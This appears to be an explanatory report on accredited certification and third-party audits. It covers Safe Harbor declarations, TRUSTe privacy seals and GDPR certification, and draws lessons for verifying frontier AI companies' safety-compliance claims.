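# Accredited certification and third-party audits for AI safety compliance

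## What certification, accreditation and audit are

In accredited certification, an independent body examines a product or an organisation and issues a certificate if it meets a set of requirements. Another body, the accreditor, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. A third-party audit requires only that someone independent of the company compare evidence with criteria and report a conclusion, whether or not a certificate follows. Consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all go through outside checks like these. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny than these do, and they want to close the gap by adopting practices from older industries.

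Specialists call the whole field conformity assessment, which covers any procedure for showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC 17000, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the field's common vocabulary. SIST (2020), the Slovenian standards institute, has adopted it as a national standard. The vocabulary does not cover the concept of compliance. In practice, a certificate shows that a product met certain written criteria, but it does not show that the maker has obeyed the law unless the law accepts the certificate as proof.

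### From a requirement to a certificate

Certification starts with a requirement, which is often too vague to check, such as "Household appliances must be safe." Someone has to turn it into certification criteria, such as how much current may leak into the metal casing or how hot the handle may get after an hour, and specify how a laboratory should test them. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the example of a water pipe. A criterion can specify either the pressure the pipe must withstand or its diameter and the gauge of copper. They prefer specifying the pressure, which leaves manufacturers free to use steel. In newer fields, writing the criteria can be the hard part. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, reviewed the European Commission's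 original proposal for the AI Act, and the first change they recommended was to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria.

The scheme owner is the organisation that writes the criteria and related rules and keeps them up to date. It can be a government, a trade association or even a certification body. When it is a certification body, one organisation both writes the criteria and judges applicants against them.

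| Party | Receives | Does | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | A requirement, often from a law or from buyers | Turns it into checkable criteria; sets the rules for tests, visits and marks | The certification scheme |
| Company | The scheme's criteria | Applies; opens its records and premises | Samples and evidence |
| Laboratory, inspector or auditor | Samples, records, access to staff | Tests the product, or compares practice with the criteria | A report |
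| Certification body | The application and the reports | Reviews the evidence, decides, checks again later | A certificate, or a refusal; later, if need be, a suspension or withdrawal |
| Accreditation body | An application from a certifier, laboratory or inspector | Assesses its competence, impartiality and consistency | Accreditation for specific tasks |

A company that wants a product certificate must first sign a contract with the certifier. IAS, an American accreditation body, uses its *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) in assessments, and the checklist lists what the contract must require. The company must give the certifier access to its equipment, premises, personnel and subcontractors, keep a record of complaints and provide it on request, report without delay any change that may affect conformity, and advertise only what the certificate covers. iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012*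 (2012) outlines the certifier's steps in order: application, evaluation, review of the results, decision, certificate, and an entry in a directory of certified items.

Certificates run for a limited time, and many schemes add surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks while the certificate is in force. An assessor may visit the factory, or buy the product in a shop and test it again. The general rules let a scheme owner leave surveillance out, so it is worth checking whether a given certificate includes it. If the product no longer meets the criteria, the certifier can suspend the certificate (restrict it temporarily) or withdraw it (revoke it). The company must then stop using advertising that refers to the certificate, but it can still sell the product unless a law makes certification a condition of sale.

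ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules to keep certifiers impartial. A certifier may not design, make, install or sell what it certifies, offer consultancy to its clients, or imply that certification would go faster with a particular consultant. It must also maintain a mechanism, usually a committee, in which no single interest predominates. This body can go to the authorities or the accreditor if management ignores its advice. Some of the rules are weaker than they appear. For example, staff who have advised on a product may not review it or decide on its certificate for a period afterwards, but the certifier itself sets the length of that period.

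The accreditor checks all this for a given task, so a body's accreditation for kettles does not cover pacemakers. Under EU product law, a member state also designates an assessment body to carry out the checks that the law requires, and that body is then called a notified body. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies themselves issue a first-party statement that they meet the standard for accreditation bodies, and staff from similar bodies may assess them.

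Every link in the chain must exist before a body can issue the first certificate. A law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can provide for certification before anyone has written the criteria or accredited a certifier. The time to first certificate is the interval between a law's adoption and the first certificate that an accredited or designated body issues under it. This interval is a fair measure of how hard the chain was to build.

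The main international standards each govern one part of this:

- ISO/IEC 17000 fixes the vocabulary.
- ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditation bodies. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, a summary by a US accreditor, gives these as competence, consistent operation and impartiality.
- ISO/IEC 17065 does the same for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO (2012) marked the current edition for revision in April 2026, and a final draft of its successor is under way.
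- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs its affairs to reach its objectives (ISO/IEC 42001 describes one for AI).
- ISO/IEC 17050 covers the supplier's declaration of conformity: part 1 the declaration, part 2 the documents that must support it.

A management-system certificate, unlike a product certificate, is based on an audit of how a company manages its work. The auditor does not test the product, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still sell a bad product.

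### Who is doing the checking

In a first-party assessment, a company checks itself. Under SIST's text, this includes work by an outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser inspecting a supplier. Consumer organisations and regulators who enforce product law in the public interest also count as second parties. Third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

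Independence is freedom from another organisation's control, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be wholly independent of a client and still want the client to pass, for instance because it hopes to earn another fee next year.

The correct term for an assessment depends on who does it. According to the matrix in *Conformity assessment approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a manufacturer may declare, test and inspect, but only third parties may certify or accredit. "Self-certification", a common phrase in law and the press, is therefore a contradiction in the standard vocabulary. The accurate term is self-declaration, which means a company's own statement that it meets the requirements, without outside confirmation.

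### Evaluation, audit, certification, licence

These four words get mixed up in discussions of AI, and the easiest way to separate them is by the question that each answers.

A model evaluation is a kind of test that measures what a model does under particular conditions. The result might be the share of requests for help with a cyberattack that the model refuses. Somebody has to set a threshold before that result can count as a pass or a fail.

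An audit assesses how far something meets requirements set in advance. It can cover a product or an organisation and its practices. For example, an auditor might check whether a company ran an evaluation when its own rules required one, tested the version of the model it later released, and reported the result accurately.

In certification, an independent body states in writing that the requirements are met, and withdraws the statement if they no longer are. An audit can supply the evidence for that statement, but many audits do not lead to certification.

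A government licence gives permission to sell or use something. The nearest term in the 2019 draft of ISO/IEC 17000 that SIST circulated is "approval", which means permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions. A government may base this permission on a certificate. Unless a law does so, having or lacking a certificate does not affect whether a product may legally be sold or used.

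### How sure the auditor is

Auditors use the terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" to distinguish audits that can involve very different amounts of work, even when they check the same claim. The terms come from accountancy, where the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 governs the checking of claims other than past financial results. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states that in its opinion the company did what it claims, in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often little more than interviews and comparisons of figures, and states only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the claim is wrong.

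Suppose a factory claims to test every appliance for current leakage before shipping it. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the line manager and compare the number of test records with the number of units shipped. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also pick serial numbers, trace each to its record, watch the line at work and retest some units. The factory could describe either audit as "independently assured" in a press release. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because the auditor checks only samples and a determined fraud can go undetected.

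ISO/IEC 17000 uses "verification" for confirming that claims about what has already happened are true, and "validation" for confirming that claims about an intended future use are plausible. A claim such as "We tested every unit" can be verified, but buyers usually care about claims such as "This machine will be safe in your kitchen", which can at best be validated.

### A coffee maker, declared and then certified

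Take a coffee maker whose heating element overheats when the tank runs dry. The manufacturer either does not know this or would rather not.

Under self-declaration, the manufacturer first chooses a standard. Carnahan and Phelps use this same appliance to warn that a standard covering the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element would not show that the pot is safe. The choice of standard can therefore make a claim misleading, and only a buyer who looks up the standard would notice. The manufacturer then tests the pot itself or pays an outside laboratory to do so. If it runs the tests itself, its own engineers could catch a false claim, but only if someone asks them to test what happens when the pot runs dry. ISO/IEC 17050 also calls for supporting documents, such as test reports. A dishonest manufacturer must leave a gap in the file or forge a report, and either may be discovered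 later, but no outsider has to read the file before the sale. Once a manager signs the declaration, the pots go on sale, and the first independent person to examine the claim may be a market inspector or someone investigating a fire.

Carnahan and Phelps consider a declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, where sellers of nonconforming products face appropriate penalties, or where there is an effective way to remove such products from the market. ANSI recommends third-party testing where the risks of non-compliance are high.

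Under accredited certification, outsiders check the product before it is sold. The scheme owner sets the criteria, so the manufacturer cannot choose a standard that covers only the cord, though the scheme owner's own standard may be poor. A laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, runs the pot dry and sees the element overheat. To avoid this result, the manufacturer would have to send in a specially built sample or have the tests moved to its own premises. The second is possible because ISO/IEC 17065 lets a certifier rely on a client's laboratory, provided that the certifier manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. The certifier then reviews whether the test reports are adequate, which gives it another chance to notice a missing test.

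A careless or corrupt certifier might still certify the pot without checking it properly. The accreditor guards against this by examining the certifier's procedures, staff competence and conflicts of interest, and it can withdraw the certifier's accreditation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a US government agency, plays much the same role for products used in American workplaces. It recognises private testing and certification bodies, holds them to ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065 as well as its own policies, and audits them.

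Once the pot is on sale, the certifier can buy an ordinary one and test it, so a specially built sample no longer helps the supplier. The supplier must also record customers' complaints, such as those about scorched worktops, and show the record to the certifier on request. Some schemes make surveillance compulsory. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to carry it out and report the results every year. Even there, the samples may come from the marketplace or from the supplier, who could choose ones that will pass.

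So the false claim faces much more scrutiny, and almost all of the extra scrutiny comes from people the manufacturer does not control. But a fault that the criteria don't mention will still pass every check. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the certificate also carries no legal guarantee of its own.

### What frontier AI companies are asked to show

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Many publish safety frameworks, which are rules on the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Outsiders want these companies to show that they have followed their frameworks and the applicable laws and standards, and that a model's risk is within the stated limit. A company's statement that it has done so is a safety-compliance claim. Until someone independent confirms it, it has the same standing as a manufacturer's own declaration about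 its coffee maker. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify such claims using non-public information, and to examine the whole company, since thieves can steal a model and staff can misuse one that was never released. In January 2026 they found that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products, and that when developers gave assessors more access, they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. There was also no accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and no body to oversee them. Brundage and colleagues propose both, along with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A coffee maker's design may stay the same for years, but they estimate that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

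## Self-declared compliance and privately sold seals

Whether anyone should believe a self-declaration depends on who can read it, who may check it, and what the company loses if it is false. EU product law and the agreements on sending personal data from Europe to the United States both rely on self-declaration, but they provide for later checks very differently. Website privacy seals add an unaccredited third party that vouches for the company for a fee.

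### Why the EU accepts declarations for kettles

The EU's Low Voltage Directive of 2014 covers most household electrical goods and does not involve notified bodies. A kettle maker arranges its own tests, compiles a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity, and then puts the CE mark on the kettle. The declaration identifies the product and the standards applied, and states that the manufacturer alone is responsible for it. The maker must keep the file and the declaration for ten years and show them to the authorities on request, but it need not publish either, so a shopper usually sees only the mark.

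This arrangement is part of what European policymakers named the New Approach. Medzini (2021), in *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, describes it as an attempt to open the European market to products without threatening consumers' safety. Legislators set broad safety requirements and leave the checkable criteria to harmonised standards. A product that meets one of these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Checking every product model before sale would take a great many assessors and delay every design change, which would be hard to justify for goods that a laboratory can buy and test later.

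The later test has to be possible, though, and the EU's rules for toys reflect this. Under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, a toymaker may declare conformity itself if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. If no such standard exists, or the toymaker has not followed it, a notified body must examine the toy. Someone must also look for false declarations. An EU regulation of 2019 lets national market surveillance authorities demand the technical file, buy samples under a cover identity and order products off the market. Member states must also set penalties heavy enough to deter. Since goods move freely across the EU, a country that hires few inspectors makes declarations less reliable for buyers in the others.

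An inspector can check a manufacturer's claim about a kettle by buying one in a shop and testing it. A company's promise to protect personal data is much harder to check because an inspector can't buy a sample of its data handling. A frontier AI company's claim to have followed its own safety framework is much harder to check for the same reason.

### The Safe Harbor list

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the United States has no comprehensive federal data protection law. The EU accepted Safe Harbor as a compromise in 2000. As Medzini explains, a company "self-certified" by declaring to the US Department of Commerce every year that it would follow seven privacy principles. The department publicly listed the companies that had joined, and European firms could send them data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer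 protection agency, could enforce these public promises because breaking one was a deceptive trade practice.

For *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), Connolly's consultancy, Galexia, downloaded all 1,597 entries on the Safe Harbor list on 17 October 2008, looked for each company's privacy policy and searched it for words such as "dispute", "complaint" and "panel". The work took four weeks and tested compliance with only one of the seven principles, which required companies to offer people an independent way to pursue a complaint. The scheme's guidance added that this had to be affordable.

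| Reason for removing an entry | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (Full list) | – | 1,597 |
| Duplicate, test file, or company with no EU personal data | 26 | 1,571 |
| Membership lapsed | 462 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy unreachable, or no mention of Safe Harbor in it | 184 | 925 |
| No information in the policy on who resolves disputes | 279 | 646 |
| Dispute or privacy programme too expensive, closed, or without the company among its members | 141 | 505 |
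| Policy available only by password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seal, or claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Only 31% of the current members passed. Many of the failures were crude. One company's entire Safe Harbor policy was a sentence claiming that its privacy measures exceeded the requirements. Another 209 organisations had chosen arbitration services whose arbitrators charged $120 to $1,200 an hour, plus administration fees, for disputes that a European regulator would have handled for free. Companies could also limit their promise to certain kinds of data, such as staff records, and only 54 of the 348 that passed covered all data.

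Some of Connolly's exclusions are debatable. He removed 151 entries only because a reader needed a password or had to request the policy, and some of those policies may have been meant for employees. If all 151 were restored, about 500 companies would pass, still under half of the current members. He also had a position to advance, as he ends by urging the United States to adopt a comprehensive privacy law. But the count of lapsed memberships hardly depends on his judgement, because the Commerce Department had itself marked 342 entries as "not current". That same month, the department told a workshop in Brussels that nearly 1,700 organisations had certified.

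Galexia read documents and did not investigate conduct, so its results do not show whether a company handled its customers' data properly. The European Commission's reviews in 2002 and 2004 had found similar defects. The 2004 review examined a tenth of the members in detail and found that fewer than half published policies reflecting all seven principles.

### False claims and who pursued them

Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to belong to Safe Harbor. More than half of these claims were over a year old, and the oldest dated from June 2003. Private seals gave little protection, because 36 of the 206 also held a seal from TRUSTe or a similar seller of privacy seals confirming their membership. Another 24 organisations said that the Commerce Department or the EU had certified them, though neither certified anyone. The department had recently added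 to the confusion by issuing a "Safe Harbor Certification Mark" for members to display. Half of the 26 organisations that used it failed Connolly's basic test.

In December 2008, eight years after the scheme began, Connolly found no sign that any US authority had acted against such claims. Soon afterwards, the FTC acted against six organisations for falsely claiming membership (Galexia 2010). In evidence to the European Parliament, Galexia (2013) acknowledged some improvement in compliance and enforcement and mentioned action against MySpace, Google and Facebook, but still considered the level of non-compliance and false claims high. Six cases for about two hundred false claims is a low rate of enforcement, though the cases may have frightened other companies into correcting their websites.

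Deception law also favours companies that say little publicly. The Commission's 2004 review pointed out that the FTC's authority over a company depended on the company's public commitment. A Safe Harbor member that published no policy was breaking the rules, but it might also have escaped the only agency able to prosecute it. Connolly could not find a working policy for 175 entries, and he would have needed a password or the company's help to read the policies of another 246.

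A company's first false statement may not cost it much. A company that settles with the FTC usually accepts a consent order, which sets rules for its future conduct. In 2014 the FTC said the maximum civil penalty for violating such an order was $16,000 per violation. Companies therefore risk fines on that scale mainly after the agency has already caught them once.

### Two annulments and a third framework

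According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the European Court of Justice invalidated Safe Harbor in 2015 because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. The court invalidated its 2016 successor, Privacy Shield, on the same grounds in 2020. Because neither ruling was based on false claims by companies, the rulings provide little evidence about whether companies' declarations were true. They do show a risk for honest companies, which lost the legal benefit of their declarations along with everyone else.

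The EU and the United States replaced Privacy Shield with the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, and companies again join by declaring their own compliance. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, appealed to the Court of Justice the following month, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026.

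On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The European Commission had relied partly on the FTC's independence when it approved the framework, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). On 31 July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, asked the Commission to examine the consequences of the ruling. Techzine's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework shaken to its core* reports that Max Schrems, whose lawsuits ended both earlier agreements, wants the Commission to withdraw its approval. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) notes that the framework remains in force unless the Commission does so or a court annuls the approval.

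American and European officials say they are untroubled. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, told a conference that the FTC could still police companies' public commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling chiefly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. That may reassure a court worried about surveillance, but it is less reassuring about companies' declarations, which the FTC enforces on the commercial side. The agency has no express mandate to protect personal data and relies on general consumer law, and Mondaq suggests that its enforcement priorities may now follow the president's more closely.

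Individual complaints also go through several steps before they reach the FTC. According to Greenstein, whom Duball quotes, the company responds first, then an independent complaints service can resolve the matter, and then there is binding arbitration. Greenstein offered this as evidence that the system does not rely too heavily on one agency. But it also means that the FTC may learn late about a company's false claims unless it looks for them.

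### Seals without an accreditor

A private seal suggests to consumers that someone other than the company has looked at its practices. In its advice to businesses, the FTC says that seals carry particular weight for "credence claims", which consumers cannot test for themselves, such as what a website does with an email address. In 1999 the agency endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. TRUSTe, founded in 1997 as a non-profit, became the best-known seller. It issued its general privacy seal without accreditation, relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and charged up to $7,999 a year.

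Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with the seal were in fact safer. He suspected adverse selection, a process in which the people with most to hide are the keenest to buy a mark of quality. If a seal is easy to get, a dubious site gains more from it than a site that visitors already trust. A seal is good news for a visitor only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sites:

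P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

To test this, Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider. SiteAdvisor's software visited each site, entered a new email address in every form it found, and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs each site offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

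Edelman found that untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have a TRUSTe seal (0.38% against 0.17%). Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without it. An email address entered at MaxMoolah, a certified site that offered free gifts, received 485 emails a week. Certified sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail an automated test in more ways.

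In response to an early draft of the study, TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the sites Edelman had named, including MaxMoolah, were no longer in its programme, and that a third had appeared on the member list because of a database error. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But if SiteAdvisor was equally harsh on every site, its harshness would not explain why sites with a seal did worse.

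The better objection is that the two companies measured different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it from offering spyware, so MaxMoolah could send excessive email and still deserve its seal. Edelman accepts this but replies that visitors took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general, so it misled them whether or not the site had earned it.

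TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. Using old membership lists, Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% among 1,467 members in January 2000, and 3.4% among 1,554 in January 2006. The earlier figures assume that sites that were untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so. Edelman argues that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, which later applicants could exploit because users were slow to notice the change. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change at a member site.

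In November 2014, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that TRUSTe had failed to carry out annual recertifications in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013, while its website said that every company with a seal was recertified each year. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008, but it kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies called it a non-profit, in wording that TRUSTe had supplied. Connolly had published a recommendation that TRUSTe make its members remove this wording in December 2008, almost six years before the FTC's charge.

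TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each recertification it had allegedly missed. The FTC's order barred it from misrepresenting its certification process and corporate status, and required more detailed reports on its separate children's privacy programme, which the agency had approved in 2001. The complaint concerned TRUSTe's public statements about its checks, whereas an accreditor would have had reason to ask for the recertification records and might have found them missing years earlier.

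### What speed is worth

BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, vetted applicants more carefully. They had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and the programme evaluated them in detail. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. That looks much better than TRUSTe's record, but three sites are very few to judge by, and Edelman's regressions showed no statistically significant effect for the BBBOnLine seal. The programme also had a backlog and slow approvals, and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants.

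Self-declaration avoids that bottleneck. The Data Privacy Framework could start without trained assessors, and it gained its 3,700 participants in a little over three years. The cost of outside certification might be enough to keep a small company out. Europeans benefit from such schemes too. A study by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more than 150 European companies among Safe Harbor's active participants, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The US Defense Department also let its contractors assess their own cybersecurity for years. A published declaration also creates evidence. Without Safe Harbor's list and the policies behind it, Connolly would have had nothing to compare, and the FTC would have had no promise to enforce.

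This evidence makes a good case for starting with declarations but a weak one for leaving them unchecked. Safe Harbor had more than a thousand current members within eight years, and about a third of them met a basic test of one principle. A consultancy established this in four weeks from public documents, so much of the unreliability came from a failure to make simple checks. The Commerce Department would have needed no accredited certifiers to delete lapsed members and refuse any company without a readable policy. However, nobody could have determined from outside whether companies actually kept their promises about data.

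There is less evidence on how much accreditation would have added. Neither Connolly nor Edelman compared self-declared companies with companies that an accredited body had certified. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both operated without accreditation, and the most obvious difference between them was how much work each did before approving a company for its seal.

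## How certification under the GDPR was built

The GDPR, which the EU adopted on 27 April 2016, put privacy seals under public supervision. TRUSTe had set its own rules and worked without an accreditor. Under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, data protection authorities must approve the certification criteria, and private certifiers need accreditation before issuing certificates. More than eight years passed before a company received the first European seal under these rules.

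### What Articles 42 and 43 require

Article 42 requires the member states, their data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Commission to encourage certification, but it sets no deadline. Certification is voluntary for companies.

The articles leave open who drafts the criteria. *What the GDPR tells about certification* (Lachaud, 2020) describes one model in which private bodies design and run schemes under the authorities' close supervision, and another in which an authority designs and runs its own. Most schemes have come from private owners, such as the accountancy group BDO in Austria, but Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, wrote its own.

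For a scheme limited to one country, the national authority approves the criteria after obtaining an opinion from the EDPB. For a scheme meant for every member state, a national authority must submit the criteria to the EDPB for approval, and the resulting certificate is a European Data Protection Seal.

The Board has eight weeks to adopt its opinion and can take six more if the matter is complex. But this period starts only once the Board's chair and the national authority agree that the file is complete. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026), Luxembourg submitted a revised version of the Europrivacy scheme on 29 January 2026, the file counted as complete on 31 March, and the Board approved the criteria on 15 April. So 61 of the 76 days passed before the time limit began to run.

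The Board approves the criteria but not the test methods. It may ask how certifiers would test against the criteria, to judge whether an audit is possible. Two certifiers could apply the same criteria with very different rigour, and the accreditor is responsible for preventing that.

Article 43 lets each member state choose its accreditor, which can be the data protection authority, the national accreditation body, or both. In Luxembourg, the data protection authority (CNPD) accredits certifiers. It first judges whether an applicant is mature enough for an audit, then audits it in full, and ends the procedure if major problems would take more than four months to fix. It aims to finish within six months of an application. Each accreditation covers one scheme and lasts five years, with an audit every year.

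The certifier then certifies a processing operation, meaning a particular use of personal data, rather than a company. The insurer Allianz, for example, obtained certificates for seven operations. Europrivacy's *New European Data Protection Seal for Allianz* mentions a worldwide online recruitment process, an online insurance service in Austria and a business intelligence platform in Italy. An Allianz customer would have to look up whether a certificate covers the operation that uses her data.

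Products and people also fall outside the two articles. Kamara explains in *4 GDPR-certification myths dispelled* that a certifier may examine a company's software or security system as part of an operation, but cannot certify it as GDPR-compliant on its own. Spain's data protection authority runs a certification scheme for data protection officers, the staff who oversee an organisation's compliance. The scheme is lawful, but authorities do not formally take it into account when they set a fine.

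A certificate lasts at most three years and is renewable. Luxembourg's scheme makes the three years conditional on a full audit every year. In October 2018, the IAPP quoted Paul Breitbarth of the compliance company Nymity, who called certification a snapshot and warned that a lot can change before a certificate expires.

A GDPR certificate has a deliberately modest legal effect. A company can present it as evidence of compliance, and an authority must consider it when deciding on a fine. The certificate does not reduce the company's responsibility or limit the authority's power to investigate. Kamara notes that it also carries no presumption of conformity, unlike a harmonised standard in EU product law. The company also enters a contract with its certifier, under which the certifier can enforce the criteria separately from the law.

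### From adoption to the first certificate

| Date | Event | Years since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR | 0 |
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply | 2.1 |
| June 2019 | The EDPB publishes its final guidance on certification and accreditation | 3.1 |
| 13 May 2022 | Luxembourg adopts GDPR-CARPA, the first national criteria | 6.0 |
| 10 October 2022 | The EDPB approves Europrivacy as the first European seal | 6.5 |
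| 12 October 2022 | Luxembourg accredits the first certification body | 6.5 |
| 2024 | European accreditors clear Europrivacy for use in accreditation | about 8 |
| 14 June 2024 | A company receives the first Europrivacy seal | 8.1 |
| 15 April 2026 | The EDPB approves Europrivacy for companies outside Europe and for data transfers | 10.0 |

Certification bodies waited longer for approval than people in the field had expected. In the autumn of 2018, Breitbarth guessed that they would be able to get it within about a year, but it took four.

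GDPR-CARPA was the first scheme to complete the approval process. CNPD's *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"* dates the first public consultation to June 2018 and the second to May 2021. According to Digital Policy Alert's *General Data Protection Regulation Certified Assurance Report based on Processing Activities*, the CNPD requested an opinion on 1 October 2021 from the EDPB, which published it on 2 February 2022. The scheme was adopted in May 2022. The first certification body was EY PFS Solutions, a Luxembourg company, and CNPD's *Certification in the field of data protection* (2022) describes its accreditation as the first in Europe.

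The scheme borrows its method from accountancy. The auditor must write a "Type 2" report under the assurance standard ISAE 3000, which requires testing whether a company's measures worked over a period as well as how they were designed. CNPD's *Luxembourg becomes the first country to introduce a certification mechanism* (2022) stresses that the auditor is formally responsible for the opinion. Grant Thornton, another accredited certifier, limits that responsibility in *About GDPR-CARPA*. The firm warns that a properly conducted audit may miss material misstatements, accepts no liability for them, and gives no assurance about compliance after the certificate ends.

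The first Europrivacy seal went to PwC Luxembourg, a professional services firm. PwC Luxembourg's *A Europe First* (2024) says that the Hungarian certifier TAM CERT awarded it on 14 June 2024 and calls it the first of its kind in Europe. This first certificate came eight years and seven weeks after the GDPR was adopted and just over six years after it began to apply.

A GDPR-CARPA certificate may have come earlier. EY PFS Solutions was accredited twenty months before PwC received its seal, and PwC claims to be first only for the European seal, which does not rule out an earlier national certificate. Neither the CNPD's history of its scheme nor Grant Thornton's description gives a date for the first certificate. According to Grant Thornton, the audit must cover at least six months. If EY followed the same rule and began its first audit period when it was accredited, it could have issued a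 certificate as early as April 2023, seven years after the GDPR's adoption. The first certificate therefore took about eight years at most, and probably not much less than seven.

### Europrivacy, from research project to seal

Europrivacy began in Privacy Flag, a research project that ran from May 2015 to May 2018 on a budget of about €4.5 million, of which the EU paid €3.1 million. *Privacy Certification* (Schiffner, 2023) traces the scheme to a tool the project built for assessing privacy risks. A new organisation in Luxembourg, the European Centre for Certification and Privacy, became the scheme owner. The CNPD was drafting GDPR-CARPA when it invited Europrivacy to discuss it. After many rounds of revision, both schemes went to the EDPB.

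Companies could get a certificate under the Europrivacy name long before the EDPB approved any criteria. In a November press release on EuropaWire (2018), the head of the software company Anonos credited its "EuroPrivacy certification" with winning attention from industry analysts. He called the company's product the first certified solution that met the GDPR's requirements for pseudonymising data, which means replacing details that identify people. No criteria had been approved under Article 42 then, and a product could not have been certified under the GDPR anyway. A buyer would have needed to know the law well to see that this was not a GDPR certification. In the same release, a CNPD commissioner welcomed Europrivacy's initiative. Lachaud points out that the GDPR does not forbid schemes outside Articles 42 and 43, and he doubts that anyone can fully monitor that market.

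The EDPB approved version 60 of the criteria four years and five months after the research project ended. By February 2023, four months later, ACCREDIA, Italy's national accreditation body, had developed the first procedure for accrediting Europrivacy certifiers, using requirements that the Italian data protection authority had set. It took the procedure to the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, so that other countries could use it too. Europrivacy says that EA's clearance allowed certifiers to seek accreditation throughout the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA). Europrivacy (2025) dates the clearance, the first accreditations and the first certificates to 2024. PwC's seal came sixteen months after ACCREDIA's procedure, and the whole process, including the research, took nine years.

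The version 60 that the scheme owner submitted in 2022 included extra checks for particular industries and technologies, but the EDPB left them out of its approval. The owner's press release, *The GDPR European Data Protection Seal Approved by the EU* (European Centre for Certification and Privacy, 2022), still advertised the scheme as addressing risks specific to an industry or technology and as suited to artificial intelligence. PwC's announcement two years later also mentioned the extra checks without saying that the EDPB had not approved them. Version 82, which the EDPB approved in April 2026, no longer includes them.

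Version 82 opens the scheme to companies outside the EEA that must obey the GDPR because they sell to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. Unless the EU has found the country's data protection adequate, the applicant needs a legal expert's report showing that local law and practice will not stop it from complying. If the applicant cannot show this, the certifier must end the process before the audit begins. A separate set of criteria, approved by the EDPB in Opinion 15/2026, covers companies abroad that are not directly subject to the GDPR but receive data from someone who is. For these transfers, certification is an alternative to self-declaration under the Data Privacy Framework.

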